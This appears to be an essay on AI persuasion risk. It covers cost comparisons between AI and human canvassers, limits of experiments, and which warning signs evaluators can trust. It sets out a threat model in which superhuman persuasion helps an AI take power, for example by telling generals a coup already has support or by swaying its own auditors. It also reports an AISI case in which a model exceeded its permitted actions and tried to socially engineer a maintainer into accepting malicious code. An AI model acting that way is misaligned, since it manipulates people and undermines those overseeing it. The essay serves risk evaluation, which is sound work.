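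Linch thinks the lies made the Zurich study more realistic, because people who misuse AI will lie too. That seems right, but researchers can't openly repeat the study. They need consent, which puts participants on their guard, and they have to correct any false beliefs afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues ended each session with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. This protects participants but also means nobody can learn how long a harmful false belief would have lasted.

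These limits tend to make AI look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is sensible for ability. But an experiment can still overstate how much the model would affect the public, because its participants are paid to listen.

### Harm without superhuman ability

The harm a persuader can do depends on how far each person moves, how many people it reaches, what each conversation costs, how long the effect lasts and whether anyone notices. None of these changes suddenly when a model matches the best human persuader. OpenAI made a similar point in 2023, when it compared a medium-level model to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

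The canvassers in the policy experiments earned £140 an hour. If each held four conversations an hour, a conversation cost £35 and moved the listener by 6.9 points. The AI moved listeners by 12.8 points. If its conversations cost 10p each:

- Canvasser = 6.9 points / £35 = 0.197 points per pound
- AI = 12.8 points / £0.10 = 128 points per pound

The AI changes opinions about 650 times as much per pound as the canvassers do. It is 350 times cheaper but less than twice as persuasive, so nearly all the advantage comes from price. An AI that moved people by only 0.1 points, far less than any human group managed, would still produce five times as much change per pound as the canvassers. The experiment's wage was generous, but at £20 an hour the AI would still change opinions about 93 times as much per pound.

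This calculation leaves out the cost of getting someone to listen. One campaign's chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it texted, or about one reply for every 59 texts. The table assumes a text costs 1p, every reply leads to a full conversation, and canvassers would get the same response rate. It also applies the decay found in the follow-up survey, where the AI kept about 15% of its effect and human persuaders kept about 5%.

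| What the buyer pays for | AI, points per pound | Canvasser, points per pound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 128 | 0.197 | 650 |
| Conversations and texts | 18.6 | 0.194 | 96 |
| The same, counting only what remains after months | 2.7 | 0.011 | Unreliable |
| Conversations, with £2.80 for each listener's time | 4.4 | 0.18 | 24 |

The third row has no useful ratio because the remaining human effect was indistinguishable from zero. The last row uses the amount the experiments paid listeners for 14 minutes. Cheap text is a much smaller advantage once a persuader has to pay for attention.

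A large ratio also doesn't guarantee a large effect. If a campaign texted a million voters and held 17,000 conversations, it would move those million voters by an average of 0.22 points at first and about 0.03 points months later. An assistant with ten million regular users wouldn't need to recruit them by text. If it moved each of them by one point, less than any human group did in the experiments, the total change would be 46 times as large as the campaign's immediate effect.

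Hackenburg and colleagues argue that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, the main limit on persuasion has been the time people can spend on personal conversations. AI could therefore have a very large effect without being superhuman if people spent enough time with it.

Such influence is harder to resist when it is concealed. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that users will have good reasons to trust what an AI tells them, and that the danger is misleading claims they don't notice rather than a pushy sales pitch. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence of this. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things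 up.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Tomaino's experiments suggest that telling people could make them easier to persuade, since they argued less with an AI. Disclosing what an AI is trying to achieve may therefore be more important than disclosing that it is an AI.

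### Why ability above the human peak could still matter

The argument from cost is about crowds. It applies less well when a decision belongs to a few people, because a million cheap conversations with the public can't replace one that wins over a general. In December 2026, Linch set out a case for treating superhuman persuasion as a danger of its own:

1. AI's ability to persuade is well within the human range today.
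2. It could go far beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Such an ability would be central to many of the earliest and likeliest ways for AI to take power.
4. Even without a takeover, it could be catastrophic, by spreading false beliefs or by fixing preferences that people would have rejected after better reflection.
5. People should therefore do much more to prevent or counteract it.

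Linch's superhuman persuader might tell each general that the others already support a coup, which could become true once enough of them believed it. It might also choose which honest experiments to run, so that the true results favoured its side. Neither method needs hypnosis or impossibly good arguments. A persuader this skilled needs only a few targets, so price hardly matters. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry, that an AI with the wrong goals could influence the people who audit it.

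*Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary argument against the second step. It suggests that people are probably hard to talk into important actions during short conversations with someone they don't trust, because being easily persuaded would have badly harmed our ancestors. This is a good reason to doubt that a stranger's chatbot could start a coup in 14 minutes, but a weaker reason to doubt that an adviser could do so after a general has consulted it every day for a year.

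After new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch also now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated research, and leans towards prioritizing a pause in AI development over work on persuasion.

No current evaluation could reliably detect the ability that worries Linch. Google DeepMind's trials include no human persuaders, and the forum percentile can't distinguish the best human from something far better. The contests with debaters and canvassers could show a much larger lead, but only in short chats between strangers. The UK institute's separate studies of deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking come closer to covering the several dimensions Linch describes. To show superhuman ability, they would still need human opponents as good as the best politicians and diplomats, working over months.

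Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a new model can win over one listener in a thousand, moving that person 80 points more than the old model did, and is otherwise unchanged. Its average effect rises by 0.08 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 1.5 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. About 3,000 conversations with the new model would give them a 95% chance of including at least one such listener, but they would still have to distinguish that person from people who changed their minds for ordinary reasons.

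### Which warning signs to trust

None of the measures a developer can collect for a warning before release, whether preference ratings, expert judgements or measured outcomes, is enough. An experiment on conspiracy theories shows why. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They instructed some of the AIs to argue against the theory and others to argue for it. Both kinds changed beliefs substantially. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and came away trusting AI more.

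High ratings would have made the misleading AI look like the better product. A measure of only the size of the change would have caused the same concern about both AIs, although one was correcting errors and the other was spreading them.

| Warning sign | What it could miss | What could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ratings | Misleading answers that people like; influence they don't notice | Charming, well-presented answers that change nobody's mind |
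| Expert judgement | Plain-looking messages whose power professionals can't predict | Impressive rhetoric, or obvious manipulation, that doesn't work |
| Measured outcomes | Rare, slow or high-stakes effects that researchers can't ethically test | Honest persuasion; large effects that fade within months |

Ratings can fall even as the danger rises. Gausen reports long-running studies in which people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. Expert reviewers can check whether a model lied, which a change on an attitude scale doesn't show. Outcomes are the best evidence of how much a model influenced people, but the model's claims also need fact-checking.

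Testers also have to decide which version of a model to test. Instructions to use only accurate information made the AI in the conspiracy experiment much less effective at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Testers who use the public version could therefore find little danger in a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. For the risks it still tracks, OpenAI tests versions that hardly ever refuse, and it would make sense to test persuasion the same way.

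Combining the three signs involves a trade-off between missing dangerous models and flagging safe ones. Suppose each sign catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. A developer who acts on any one sign will catch 97% of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 27% of the safe ones. A developer who waits for all three will wrongly flag only 0.1% of the safe models but catch only 34% of the dangerous ones. In practice the errors aren't independent. If all three tests use short chats with strangers, for example, they will all miss an ability that depends on months of trust.

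A test of one ability may also reveal another dangerous one. In the summer of 2026, according to AISI, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge exceeded its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The attempt targeted one person and was not measured on an attitude scale. AISI learned of it by examining what the model had done.
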